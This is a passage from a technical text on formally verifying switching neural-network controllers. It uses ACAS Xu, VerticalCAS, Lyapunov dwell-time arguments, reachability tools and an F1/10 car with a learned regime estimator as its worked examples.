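Each query pairs the regime the controller has selected with the regime it is actually in, so two regimes need four queries and n regimes need n². If the selected and actual regimes match, the query checks the right network on the observations it will receive. Otherwise, it checks whether selecting the wrong network can violate the actual regime's specification.

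Suppose the selector uses the ice controller, u = 2, when a wheel-slip signal s exceeds 0.5, and the dry controller, u = x, otherwise. If s never exceeds 0.4 on a dry road, the selector never uses the ice controller there, so the query for that mistake has no solution. If s can reach 0.55 on a dry road, then s = 0.52 with x = 4 is a counterexample, because the car brakes at 2 when it needs to brake at 4. Both results depend on the stated range of s for each surface, which comes from knowledge of the sensor.

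The selector's decision boundary at s = 0.5 needs its own query, because a rounding error there can change which controller runs. The engineer takes a narrow band around the boundary, for example from 0.49 to 0.51, and checks both controllers throughout it. Each controller must satisfy the requirements of every regime that can produce a signal in the band. If both surfaces can produce such a signal, the check will fail whenever the obstacle is closer than 25 metres at 10 m/s, because no command satisfies both clauses in that case.

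Verifiers do not always support such a selector. Kaulen and colleagues describe a database index in which one network's prediction decides which of several others runs next. The team that turned it into a competition benchmark found this "switch" inconvenient or impossible to verify with existing tools, so they trained one larger network to replace them all, but a proof about that network does not apply to the original index. An engineer who has to keep the selector can split the problem by hand into one query per selected network, adding conditions on the selector's scores.

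Blending the controllers smoothly instead of switching between them avoids the jump, but the blended command can be wrong for both regimes. With equal weights, the dry and ice controllers above would command (x + 2)/2, which for any x above 2 is too little for the dry road and too much for the ice. The verifier also has to bound products, because each weight multiplies a command. Alpha-beta-CROWN bounds a product above and below with planes, and these bounds tighten as the region shrinks.

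### ACAS Xu, a bank of 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the standard test of these methods on a controller with regimes. Each of its 45 networks serves one regime, a combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. According to Bak and Tran, the advisories are "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the system rounds the time to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 or 100 seconds. When the two aircraft fly at the same altitude, the time is 0, so only five of the networks run.

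Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Neither part of the regime is an input. The solver's query for a property such as "if the previous advisory was weak left and vertical separation is large, then …" therefore omits the "if" condition. The engineer applies that condition only by choosing the matching network file, and the solver cannot detect a wrong choice.

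The negation also depends on how the property uses the scores. For "never advise clear of conflict", the solver looks for an input where that advisory has the lowest score, so four inequalities must all hold. For "always advise strong right", it looks for an input where at least one of the other four advisories scores as low as strong right or lower, so any one of four inequalities is enough.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues made the first thorough check of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Ordinary solvers encode a ReLU neuron as a choice between two cases and can end up trying every combination. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It gives each neuron one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron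 into its two cases only after repairing it five times. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on the variables often determined which case applied to each remaining neuron. Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries with a four-hour limit, whereas none of the five other solvers solved more than three.

Katz and his co-authors then checked ten properties, each on a stated set of networks.

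| Property | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | all | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
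| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | all | 0 | 0 |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total, including 50 hours for property 6. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are not guaranteed to be sound, because their solver used rounded arithmetic and only monitored the accumulated error.

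The 35 failures of property 2 came from a fault in the specification, which did not allow for an intended difference between regimes. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable.

The yearly competition still uses the ten properties, and Kaulen and colleagues allow 116 seconds for each check. Most checks no longer need that long. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists times for each instance. In a run of nearly twenty consecutive instances, the fastest tool finished each in under 1.5 seconds, while slower tools took up to about 28 seconds. The hardware has changed since 2017, so better algorithms do not account for all of the improvement.

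Katz and colleagues made the list of networks part of each property, but the competition version drops some of these guards. It checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. This is harmless for comparing tools, but a counterexample on a network outside a property's original list may not be a fault in the controller.

A verifier's speed on ACAS Xu is also a poor predictor of its speed on other networks of the same size. One benchmark in the 2025 competition rewrites existing networks, including ACAS Xu, so that they compute exactly the same function but have more neurons whose ranges cross zero. The rewritten networks are harder to verify. Another benchmark tests the verifiers themselves with false properties whose counterexamples are well hidden. A verifier that reports proving one of them probably has a bug.

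### From a network property to safety for unlimited time

The ten ACAS Xu properties, like most properties written by intuition, leave out how the aircraft moves, so satisfying them does not rule out a collision. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead derive the network property from a safety proof about the motion, using a method called VerSAILLE.

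The check starts with a control envelope, a rule that defines which commands are permitted in each state without choosing among them. For the car on a dry road, the envelope could permit every u between v²/(2d) and 8. An engineer proves in differential dynamic logic that the car is safe whichever permitted command it uses at each step, for any number of steps. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true as long as every command is permitted. Here the invariant is v² ≤ 16d, which means the car can still stop with full braking.

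A tool called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula that is true of a state and a command only if the envelope permits that command. The property for the network is:

if the state satisfies the invariant, then the envelope permits the network's command.

The verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network issues a command that the envelope forbids. If no such state exists, the car is safe under the network's control for unlimited time, by induction. The car starts inside the invariant, so the network's first command is permitted. The existing proof then shows that the car is still inside the invariant when the controller next runs, so the same reasoning applies to each later command.

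The worked network passes this test on a dry road. Inside the invariant, x = v²/(2d) lies between 0 and 8. With c = 0, the network commands exactly x, which the envelope permits. This single check therefore shows, without simulating the car, that the car never hits the obstacle on a road that stays dry. There is no such result for the ice clause, because an envelope for ice would have to include steering and would need its own proof.

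Properties derived in this way are hard to check with standard tools because they contain products and squares, such as v² ≤ 16d, and can combine dozens of conditions with "and" and "or". Most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, to translate the properties. It replaces nonlinear conditions with linear approximations and divides the inputs into regions so that the verifier examines each region only once. In their aircraft study this produced about 19,000 queries, where a naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion. If the verifier finds an apparent violation, Mosaic checks it against the original nonlinear condition, which is feasible because a ReLU network is linear on a small enough region.

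The method was also applied to a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, which again uses a different network for each previous advisory. The other aircraft was assumed to be in level flight. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the system told the pilot to climb and then reversed the advice to a steep descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

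The two networks that passed never give forbidden advice in level-flight encounters, except possibly "clear of conflict", which the study did not examine. Both had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. When either network issues a new advisory, a different network takes over, and it may be one of the six that failed, so the bank as a whole is unsafe.

The method works only if someone has already proved an envelope safe. The largest networks it had handled had 270 neurons, which is large enough for many controllers that read a few measured quantities but far too small for one that works from camera images.

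### Envelopes that fail under tiny errors

A VerSAILLE proof treats sensing, arithmetic and actuation as exact. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) found that some envelopes with correct safety proofs become unsafe under arbitrarily small errors.

Their simplest example is a robot at distance p from a wall. It chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds and can only move towards the wall. The envelope permits any v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p, so the robot cannot cover more than the remaining distance before it chooses again. This is safe in exact arithmetic. But once the robot reaches the wall, only v = 0 is permitted, and the slightest positive error in v causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because further errors can carry the robot forward a little at a time and it cannot move back. The solution is to let the robot reverse and to permit only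 velocities that would still be safe with the largest error added. The envelope then tolerates any error up to half the robot's maximum speed.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert test an envelope for this flaw using a two-player game. One player picks a command that the envelope permits, and the other picks the error and anything else the environment can vary. The envelope is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. Engineers should run this test before they check any network, because if the envelope fails, no network can pass the check against it. Otherwise, they might spend weeks retraining a network when the fault is in the envelope.

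The cruise-control envelope from the 2024 study failed because it allowed the car to get so close to the vehicle in front that only maximum braking, delivered exactly, would prevent a crash. The study revised the envelope and proved the new one safe and robust. It then reverified the same network, allowing an error of up to 1.0 in the acceleration. The check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when no error was allowed. Finally, the study generated code that runs the network in limited-precision arithmetic, with rounding errors within the same bound.

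When a network chooses among a few fixed actions, even a small error near a decision boundary can change its choice, for example from braking to coasting. This is true of every such network, so the proof has to show that both actions are safe wherever the choice can change. For a cruise-control network with three actions, the proof took about a minute.

The dry-road envelope for the car has the same flaw as the cruise-control one. When v² = 16d, the only permitted command is 8 m/s². If the brakes deliver 7.9, the car leaves the invariant and can no longer stop in time. To allow for an error of up to 0.5, the engineer can shrink the invariant to v² ≤ 15d and permit only commands between v²/(2d) + 0.5 and 8. The worked network fails this stricter test because it commands exactly v²/(2d). The modified network

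u = ReLU(x + 0.5 − 10c) + 1.5c

passes. It commands x + 0.5 on a dry road and 1.5 on ice, which leaves a margin of 0.5 in both regimes. If the brakes are exact, the same margin also lets the dry clause survive a small error in the regime input, up to a c of about 0.06.

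## Proving safety when the controller switches between known regimes

The proof that the car never hits the obstacle holds on a road that stays dry. On a road with patches of ice, the controller has to keep switching between control laws. Even if it always identifies the surface correctly, and an engineer has proved each law correct for its own surface, the car can still be unsafe, because each proof assumes that the surface stays the same. The problem is easiest to see in a system that has to settle at a target.

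### Two stable systems that are unstable together

Let the state be a pair x = (x₁, x₂) that should return to the origin after any disturbance. In regime i the closed loop obeys ẋ = Aᵢx, where semicolons separate the rows of each matrix:

A₁ = [−0.1, 1; −10, −0.1] and A₂ = [−0.1, 10; −1, −0.1].

Both matrices have eigenvalues −0.1 ± 3.16i. The real part is negative, so if the system stays in either regime forever, the state spirals in to the origin, completing a turn about every two seconds.

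The spirals are elliptical. If we ignore the slow decay, A₁ moves the state clockwise along an ellipse 10x₁² + x₂² = constant, which is √10 ≈ 3.2 times as tall as it is wide. The ellipse for A₂ is x₁² + 10x₂² = constant, which has the same shape rotated by 90°.

Suppose the controller uses A₁ where x₁·x₂ is negative and A₂ elsewhere, and the state starts at (0, 1). The state moves clockwise into the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, so A₂ applies and the state moves along the wide ellipse towards the x₁ axis. Without decay, it would arrive at a distance of √10 from the origin. The quarter turn takes 0.497 seconds, during which decay multiplies the distance by 0.95, so the state arrives at (3.01, 0). Then x₁·x₂ becomes negative, the controller switches to A₁, and the state moves along the tall ellipse to (0, −9.05). Every quarter turn multiplies the distance from the origin by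 about 3, and a full turn multiplies it by about 82.

If the controller uses the two matrices the other way round, the distance shrinks to 30% of its value every quarter turn, much faster than in either regime alone. The instability comes entirely from where the controller switches.

### How long each regime has to last

A Lyapunov function measures progress towards the target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. The two ellipses supply one for each regime: V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂². Along a run of A₁,

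dV₁/dt = 20x₁(−0.1x₁ + x₂) + 2x₂(−10x₁ − 0.1x₂) = −0.2V₁,

so V₁ decays at a rate λ = 0.2 per second. The same calculation gives the same rate for V₂ under A₂.

Switching is a problem because it can multiply the value used to measure progress by up to 10. V₁ is ten times V₂ on the x₁ axis, and V₂ is ten times V₁ on the x₂ axis. The ratio is never larger than this, so Vᵢ ≤ μVⱼ with μ = 10.

Suppose each regime lasts at least τ seconds. In that time the active function falls to at most e^(−λτ) of its value, and the switch then multiplies it by at most μ. From the start of one regime to the start of the next, the active function changes by a factor of at most μe^(−λτ). This is below 1 when

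τ > ln(μ)/λ,

which here is ln(10)/0.2, or about 11.5 seconds. If the dwell time exceeds this value, the active function shrinks geometrically and the state tends to the origin, whenever the switches come.

This bound is almost exact, though such bounds can be very pessimistic. If the controller switches every 11.42 seconds, which is eleven half turns and a quarter turn, each switch can happen when the state is on the worst axis. The distance then still grows by 0.9% per switch.

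Some stays in a regime can be short. After k switches in T seconds, the active function is at most μᵏe^(−λT) times its starting value, so it is enough for the switches to average fewer than one per 11.5 seconds in the long run.

A stable system can still be unsafe, because its state could enter an unsafe region before settling. The same functions give a safety bound if every regime, including the first, lasts at least 11.5 seconds. If the state starts at distance r, the active function never exceeds 10r². Both functions are at least the square of the distance, so the state never gets further away than √10·r. The system is safe if all unsafe states lie beyond that distance.

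An engineer can build a minimum stay into a controller that chooses its own regimes. Nobody can impose one on the weather, so for a road surface the dwell time is an assumption about the world. (A long stay also gives a controller time to identify the regime, which is a separate use of the same assumption.)

### Switching only where the new function is lower

If the system can switch only in certain states, the controller may not need to wait between switches. The method of multiple Lyapunov functions requires each Vᵢ to decrease while regime i is active, and requires Vⱼ(x) < Vᵢ(x) wherever the system can switch from regime i to regime j. The value of the active function then decreases at all times, including at switches.

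In the worked example, V₁ is lower than V₂ where the state is closer to the x₂ axis than to the x₁ axis, so this condition allows the controller to switch from A₂ to A₁ only there. The destructive rule makes that switch on the x₁ axis, which multiplies the value of the active function by 10, while the reversed rule makes it on the x₂ axis, which divides the value by 10.

Lyapunov functions are hard to find by hand for nonlinear systems. Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, train neural networks to serve as the functions. They define Vᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(0), where vᵢ is the network's output, so each function is zero at the origin automatically. Training minimises the average of three penalties over sampled states:

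- max(0, dVᵢ/dt + ε), where Vᵢ does not fall fast enough,
- max(0, ε − Vᵢ), where Vᵢ is not clearly positive,
- max(0, Vⱼ − Vᵢ + ε), where a switch from i to j is possible but Vⱼ is not clearly lower.

The small margin ε keeps the functions away from the limit of each condition. A total penalty of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states, so after each training step the solver dReal searches the whole region for a state that violates one. Any state it finds is added to the training samples, and training continues until the solver finds no counterexample. The search leaves out a small ball around the origin, where the values are so close to zero that rounding could make the result unreliable.

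Huang and colleagues found suitable functions in all four of their experiments, each with two state variables. The first was a pendulum that switches between weak and strong damping in two narrow bands of angle. The second was a milder version of the worked example. The worst switching would make the distance grow by about 13% per quarter turn, but the system can switch only inside two small squares. The other two systems had three regimes each. One ran in discrete time, and the other was nonlinear and ran in continuous time.

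The second experiment did not need a neural network, because a few lines of algebra confirm that the functions x₁² + 2x₂² and 2x₁² + x₂² satisfy every condition. The experiment shows that the training loop can find a valid pair, but not that it can do so for systems where algebra fails.

The nonlinear experiment shows a gap in the guarantee. Huang and colleagues conclude that every run from the disc they checked ends up near the origin, but a run can leave the disc, and the solver checked nothing outside it. In the first regime of this system, ṡ = −s + 2s²v and v̇ = −v, so the product p = s·v obeys ṗ = 2p(p − 1) and grows without limit once it exceeds 1. A run that starts at s = v = 2, inside the disc of radius 3, has p = 4. It reaches infinity in about 0.14 seconds without entering the region where it could switch to another regime. To close the gap, an engineer can find the smallest value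 that any Vᵢ takes on the edge of the disc. The guarantee then covers the runs whose active Vᵢ starts below that value, since they can never reach the edge.

The method also depends on restricting where switches happen. If the system could switch in both directions at the same state, V₁ would have to be both lower and higher than V₂ there. Allowing equality does not help much, because the two functions would then have to be the same wherever the regimes can switch, and in the worked example no function decreases under both matrices. Huang and colleagues warn that unrestricted switching stalls training because it pushes the functions into similar shapes. A road that can turn icy anywhere poses this problem unless the engineer has a map of the ice or a dwell time.

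### Following a set of states through a switch

A collision-avoidance system has no target to settle at. It has to stay out of a set of unsafe states, and the usual way to prove this is to enclose the reachable set step by step. With a switching controller, the tool has to store the active regime with each set of states. At every control step, it

1. bounds the active network's outputs over the set, to find which commands are possible,
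2. cuts the set wherever the command or the regime changes,
3. moves each piece through the dynamics for one control period and checks whether it touches an unsafe state,
4. records which network will run next on each piece.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, somewhere between 38 and 42 metres from the obstacle, and a map shows that ice begins at 40 metres. This splits the range of possible distances into two pieces. Beyond 40 metres, the road is dry and the controller commands braking of between 1.19 and 1.25 m/s². Closer in, on the ice, it commands 2 m/s². After half a second, the speed is about 9.4 m/s for the dry piece and exactly 9 m/s for the icy piece.

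If the tool does not cut the set, it has to allow any of these commands at any distance. The result then includes impossible states, such as a car 38 metres away that brakes at only 1.19, and these can cause a false alarm many steps later.

Cutting a set wherever the command changes can quickly multiply the number of pieces to track. If each piece contained states for all five ACAS Xu advisories at every step, twenty steps would produce 5²⁰ pieces, about 95 trillion. Loose enclosures make this worse, because they are larger and so more likely to extend across a boundary where the command changes.

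### What current tools can handle

ARCH-COMP, the yearly comparison of tools for closed-loop systems, had four entrants in its neural-controller category in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks, the same as the year before. In one, a car controlled by a network with five layers of 20 neurons follows another car that suddenly slows down, and the tool has to prove that the gap stays large enough for 5 seconds. The lead car's starting position can vary by 20 metres, but the following car's can vary by only one metre, and each car's starting speed by only 0.2 m/s. In another benchmark, a network with 500 neurons steers a simple vehicle for 10 seconds from a starting area 0.05 units wide.

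The VerticalCAS benchmark is a simplified collision-avoidance system that issues climb or descend advisories to a pilot. Its controller switches between nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, so each new advisory also selects the network that runs a second later. The pilot can comply with several different accelerations, which further increases the number of possible trajectories.

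Sasaki and colleagues note that the tool immrax treats the command as changing continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold it constant between control steps. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one violates the specification, it repeats that run using sets to rule out a rounding error. CROWN-Reach, built on alpha-beta-CROWN, splits the starting set and processes the parts in parallel.

Long runs take a lot of computation to verify, even without switching. To reduce this, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute sets of states forwards from the starting states for most of the run, and backwards from the unsafe states for the last few steps. The backward sets contain every state that might become unsafe in those steps. The system is safe for the whole run if no forward set contains an unsafe state and the last forward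 set overlaps none of the backward sets.

To prove that the system reaches a goal, the backward sets must instead contain only states that are certain to reach it. This is harder, because an enclosure that is slightly too large would make the proof unsound. FABRIC proposes a smaller set and uses forward analysis to check that every state in it reaches the goal.

Akinwande and colleagues compared this strategy with forward analysis alone, using three sizes of network for each system:

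| System | Steps forwards + backwards | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 15 + 5 | 2–3 s | 6–9 s | 10–17 s |
| Simple vehicle | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s | 261–385 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s | 7,350–10,659 s |

A single forward run settles both properties, while FABRIC needs one run for each. FABRIC's two runs together were 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as the forward run on the vehicle but took up to twice as long on the aircraft. Each system had a single network. With a bank of networks, FABRIC's backward part would also have to consider every network that could have been active one step earlier.

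### Two results about ACAS Xu

Like VerticalCAS, ACAS Xu switches networks when its advisory changes. Bak and Tran found that ACAS Xu can cause collisions, but another study proved it safe in ten encounters. Both results can be true because they cover different starting states.

In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues chose ten encounters, such as a head-on approach and a chase from behind. They ran two tools, NNV and nnenum, on the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude. With both tools, they showed that the aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart in all ten encounters, given some uncertainty about where the protected aircraft starts but with each speed and initial heading fixed at a single value.

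With nnenum, the starting position could vary by 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. The tool split its sets whenever more than one advisory was possible, and the number of branches stayed manageable. The smaller sets needed splitting less often and made the tool's linear approximation of the aircraft's motion more accurate.

With NNV, the position could vary by only 100 feet either way. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also skipped the early part of each encounter, when the system advises "clear of conflict", and added the uncertainty afterwards. When the intruder chased the protected aircraft from behind, uncertainty in both directions made the sets split until the computer ran out of memory, so they kept it in only one direction.

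The backward search by Bak and Tran starts from all the collision states, divided into 1,267,200 parts by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are closing vertically. When the turn rate is known, the motion over one second is a linear map, so the search can reverse it exactly. It then checks each of the five networks that could have run a second earlier and keeps only the states in which that network gives the advisory in question. Rounding the state to a grid makes this practical, because the search has to run the network only once per grid cell. A branch ends when no earlier state remains, or when it reaches a state before the encounter, in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart.

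| | Forward study of ten encounters | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 5 of 45 | all 45 |
| Starting distance | 43,736 ft in eight encounters, 87,472 and 120,000 ft in the others | anything over 60,760 ft |
| Speed of protected aircraft | one value per encounter | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Speed of intruder | one value per encounter | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Time between advisories | 2 s | 1 s |
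| Result | no collision in any encounter | collisions |

When Bak and Tran replayed the collisions in the original system, without the grid, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the intruder approaches fast from beyond the system's range. The system commands a turn as soon as it can, but the protected aircraft is too slow to get clear. A longer range might fix this. Another collision, after 159 seconds, is probably caused by a switch. As the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction, the network's input jumps and the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right" seconds before the crash.

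Both studies assumed exact sensors and instant compliance. These assumptions weaken the proofs of safety, but they make the collisions stronger evidence against the system because it fails even in ideal conditions. The ten proofs remain valid, but they cover ten small boxes in a very large space of encounters. Most of these boxes begin inside the system's range, while all the collisions begin outside it.

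### Merging branches into cells

A tool can also limit branching by merging sets. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) divided the states of a VerticalCAS encounter into 653,600 cells. A verifier then determined which advisories each of the nine networks could give within each cell. This took 52.5 million queries but only 5.54 hours of processor time.

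The analysis starts from every cell at the greatest time before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. At each step it finds every cell the aircraft could enter next, assuming that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. Branches that reach the same cell with the same previous advisory merge, so the number of combinations is at most nine times the number of cells. Merging makes the enclosure looser because the analysis does not record which states in the cell the branches came from.

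Merging can also prove safety for unlimited time. The reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation, and it contained no collision. Every later step would give the same set, so no collision can ever happen. The proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot's acceleration stays close to a standard value for each advisory. It holds for deviations of up to 5 ft/s², where the guaranteed vertical separation is 101 feet and anything under 100 feet counts as a collision. It fails at 6 ft/s², but this may be because the enclosure overestimates the reachable set.

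The proof also fails if the pilot may react up to three seconds late. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the system advises descending, but the pilot is still following earlier advice to climb. The aircraft passes above the intruder, so the system changes its advice to "climb" just as the pilot begins to descend. The sequence can repeat until the aircraft collide. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that forbids a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded. Like a dwell time, the rule makes the system safe by restricting switching.

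The same method needs much more computation for HorizontalCAS, a similar system that advises turns. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, and the analysis took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, even with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The analysis proved a separation of 1,046 feet, but the proof failed once the turn rates could vary even slightly. Retrained networks, which gave advisories more readily, tolerated a variation of 0.2 degrees per second. With a position error of 5%, many cells permitted both "strong left" and "strong right", so the analysis could not exclude endless reversals.

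Bak and Tran ran their backward search at the same two speeds on the larger ACAS Xu networks and proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds. The cell method is slower because it has to bound each network's output over a whole cell, but its proof covers the original networks.

### Advisories that can still be made safe

Building future switches into the property that each network must satisfy can remove the need for reachable sets. For a system that advises pilots, it would be too strict to require that the aircraft be safe if the pilot followed the current advisory for the rest of the encounter, because the system can change its advice a second later.

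*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) uses a weaker requirement that earlier researchers had developed for lookup tables. An advisory is "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it for one second and still avoid the intruder by then switching to the strongest climb or descent. The networks must give a safeable advisory whenever one exists. If they do, and the encounter begins in a state with a safeable advisory, the aircraft never collide. The argument is by induction, like the one for a control envelope.

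The boundaries of the safeable regions are curves, which the verifier Reluplex cannot handle. Julian and colleagues replaced them with straight segments, placed so that the check covered too much rather than too little, and divided the climb rates into 100 narrow ranges. For nine VerticalCAS networks, this gave 42,032 queries. Reluplex solved them in 11 hours and found counterexamples for 3,957 of them (9.4%).

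About two thirds of the counterexamples were "clear of conflict" advisories, and some of these were wrong because a collision was imminent. Many other counterexamples were caused by the requirement itself. In some encounters, "climb" is safeable on one side of a single point and "descend" on the other, and no other advisory is safeable nearby. The network would have to change its advice at exactly that point, but a trained network is always slightly off, so the requirement has the same flaw as an envelope that permits only one exact command.

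A counterexample of this kind does not prove that the aircraft can collide, because the check includes states that an encounter might never reach when the system is in use. Julian and colleagues propose checking only the states where at least two advisories are safeable, which would give the network a small region in which to change its advice. They had not yet established whether passing this weaker check guarantees that a network is safe.

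## Verifying a controller that has to infer its regime

The aircraft systems store their previous advisory, which always determines which network to run. A car in an unfamiliar corridor has no such record, so its controller has to infer from sensor readings whether a corner lies ahead, and that inference can be wrong.

Ivanov and colleagues proved that a simulated F1/10 car gets round any track built from five types of segment without touching a wall. They verified the regime estimator and the driving networks as a single controller, so the proof allows for wrong guesses about the segment type.

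### Two networks that drive and six that guess

The corridors are 1.5 metres wide. Each segment is straight or turns left or right, by 90 degrees for an ordinary turn and 120 for a sharp one. The throttle is constant, so the controller only sets the steering angle, which it does ten times a second. The car's top speed at this throttle is 2.4 m/s. The controller receives 21 LiDAR distances, at angles from 115 degrees left to 115 degrees right, each capped at 5 metres. The real sensor has far more rays, but the work of verification grows exponentially with their number.

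Reinforcement learning produced two driving networks, one for the 90-degree right turn and one for the 120-degree. Each has two layers of 64 neurons, according to the main text (an appendix gives 32). The training rewarded every step without a crash and, before the corner, penalised distance from the middle of the corridor. For a left turn, the car mirrors the scan and reverses the steering command. On a straight, it uses the 90-degree network, which also keeps it close to the middle.

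The estimator consists of six smaller networks. One is an entry classifier, which predicts the segment type from a scan. The other five are exit detectors, one per type, which output 1 when the scan suggests that the car is no longer in that type of segment. At each control step, the car runs the exit detector for its current estimate. If the output is 0, the car keeps that estimate, and if it is 1, the entry classifier makes a new one from the same scan.

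The car can recover from misclassifying a segment because of how its exit detectors were trained. Each detector learned to output 0 on scans from its own type of segment and 1 on scans from the first 50 centimetres of every other type. If the entry classifier picks the wrong type, the detector for that type should output 1 at the next step, a tenth of a second later, and the classifier runs again.

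### Why an early wrong guess can be harmless

When the car enters a 90-degree right turn, its LiDAR scan is the same as on a straight for roughly the first metre, so no estimator could tell the two apart. The wall facing the car is 6.5 metres from the start of the segment, beyond the LiDAR's range. The neighbouring rays, 11.5 degrees to either side of the forward ray, hit the side walls about 4 metres ahead, before the opening on the right, which begins at 5 metres.

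A wrong guess before a corner does little damage because the car should keep to the middle of the corridor in either case, and both driving networks learned to do that. Confusing a straight with a 90-degree right turn does not even change which network runs. After the first metre, the car still has about 4 metres, or more than one and a half seconds, to correct its guess before the corner begins. In simulation, the estimator sometimes named the wrong type far from a turn and then switched to the correct one.

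Close to a corner, a wrong guess could cause a crash, since a network trained for a 90-degree turn may steer too little in a 120-degree one. Ivanov and his co-authors use a verifier that tracks the car under whichever network the estimator selects and checks whether the car reaches a wall, so they did not have to decide where wrong guesses stop being harmless.

A check on the networks alone would be too strict here, because an unsuitable command matters only if the car cannot recover from it. Whether it can recover depends on how far away the corner is and how soon the estimator corrects itself.

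### Two conditions that cover every track

Each segment type has a pre-region, a set of states in which the car may enter it, and a post-region, a set of states in which the car may leave it. The proof rests on two conditions:

- **Safe progress:** from every state in a type's pre-region, the whole controller brings the car to that type's post-region without touching a wall, and the car does not leave the segment at any other point first.
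- **Safe switching:** whenever the car leaves one segment from its post-region, it enters the next segment in that segment's pre-region, whatever type comes next.

Every starting state must also lie in a pre-region, and the segment must end at every state in a post-region. Safety then follows by induction. The car starts in a pre-region, so it reaches the post-region safely and enters the next segment in a pre-region, where the argument repeats. The same reasoning proves that the car never gets stuck, because it completes each segment it enters. The only extra assumption is that infinitely many switches cannot happen in a finite time, which is true of a car with limited speed on segments of fixed minimum length.

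The proof does not refer to any particular track. The model allows any segment type to follow any other or itself, so the switching condition covers 25 ordered pairs. The same proof therefore covers all of the nearly 9.8 million possible sequences of ten segments. Nearly all the work is in proving safe progress, since checking a pair takes little computation: it only requires converting one box of states to the next segment's coordinates and testing whether it fits inside another box.

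The theorem covers controllers that depend only on the current scan, but the estimator also stores its last guess. That guess can carry over from one segment to the next, yet the published regions list only the car's position, heading and speed. An engineer who reuses the method should therefore prove safe progress for every guess the car might still hold when it enters a segment.

### Finding the regions from simulated runs

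A pre-region must be small enough to exclude states from which the car crashes, but large enough to contain all the states in which the previous segment ends. Ivanov and his co-authors use an algorithm to find such regions. It represents each region as a box and learns from two kinds of example. An unsafe example is a starting state that led to a crash, so no pre-region may contain it. An implication example is a pair of states in which one led to the other, so if a region contains the earlier state, the next region must contain the later one.

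Suppose, to simplify, that only the distance from the left wall matters and that the car starts at 0.80 metres. All the pre-regions begin as that single value. A simulated run through a right turn ends at 0.82, so the post-region for right turns has to include 0.82. Any segment can come next, so every pre-region must stretch from 0.80 to 0.82. A run from 0.82 might end at 0.83, and the pre-regions would then have to stretch to 0.83. The process ends when simulation produces no values outside the existing regions. It fails if a region would have to include an unsafe example, or if a post-region would have to extend beyond the states where the segment ends.

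For a given set of examples, the algorithm finds the smallest boxes that satisfy them all, if any exist, and needs at most one round per implication example. The boxes are only candidates because they come from simulation, so the verifier must then prove that they satisfy the progress condition.

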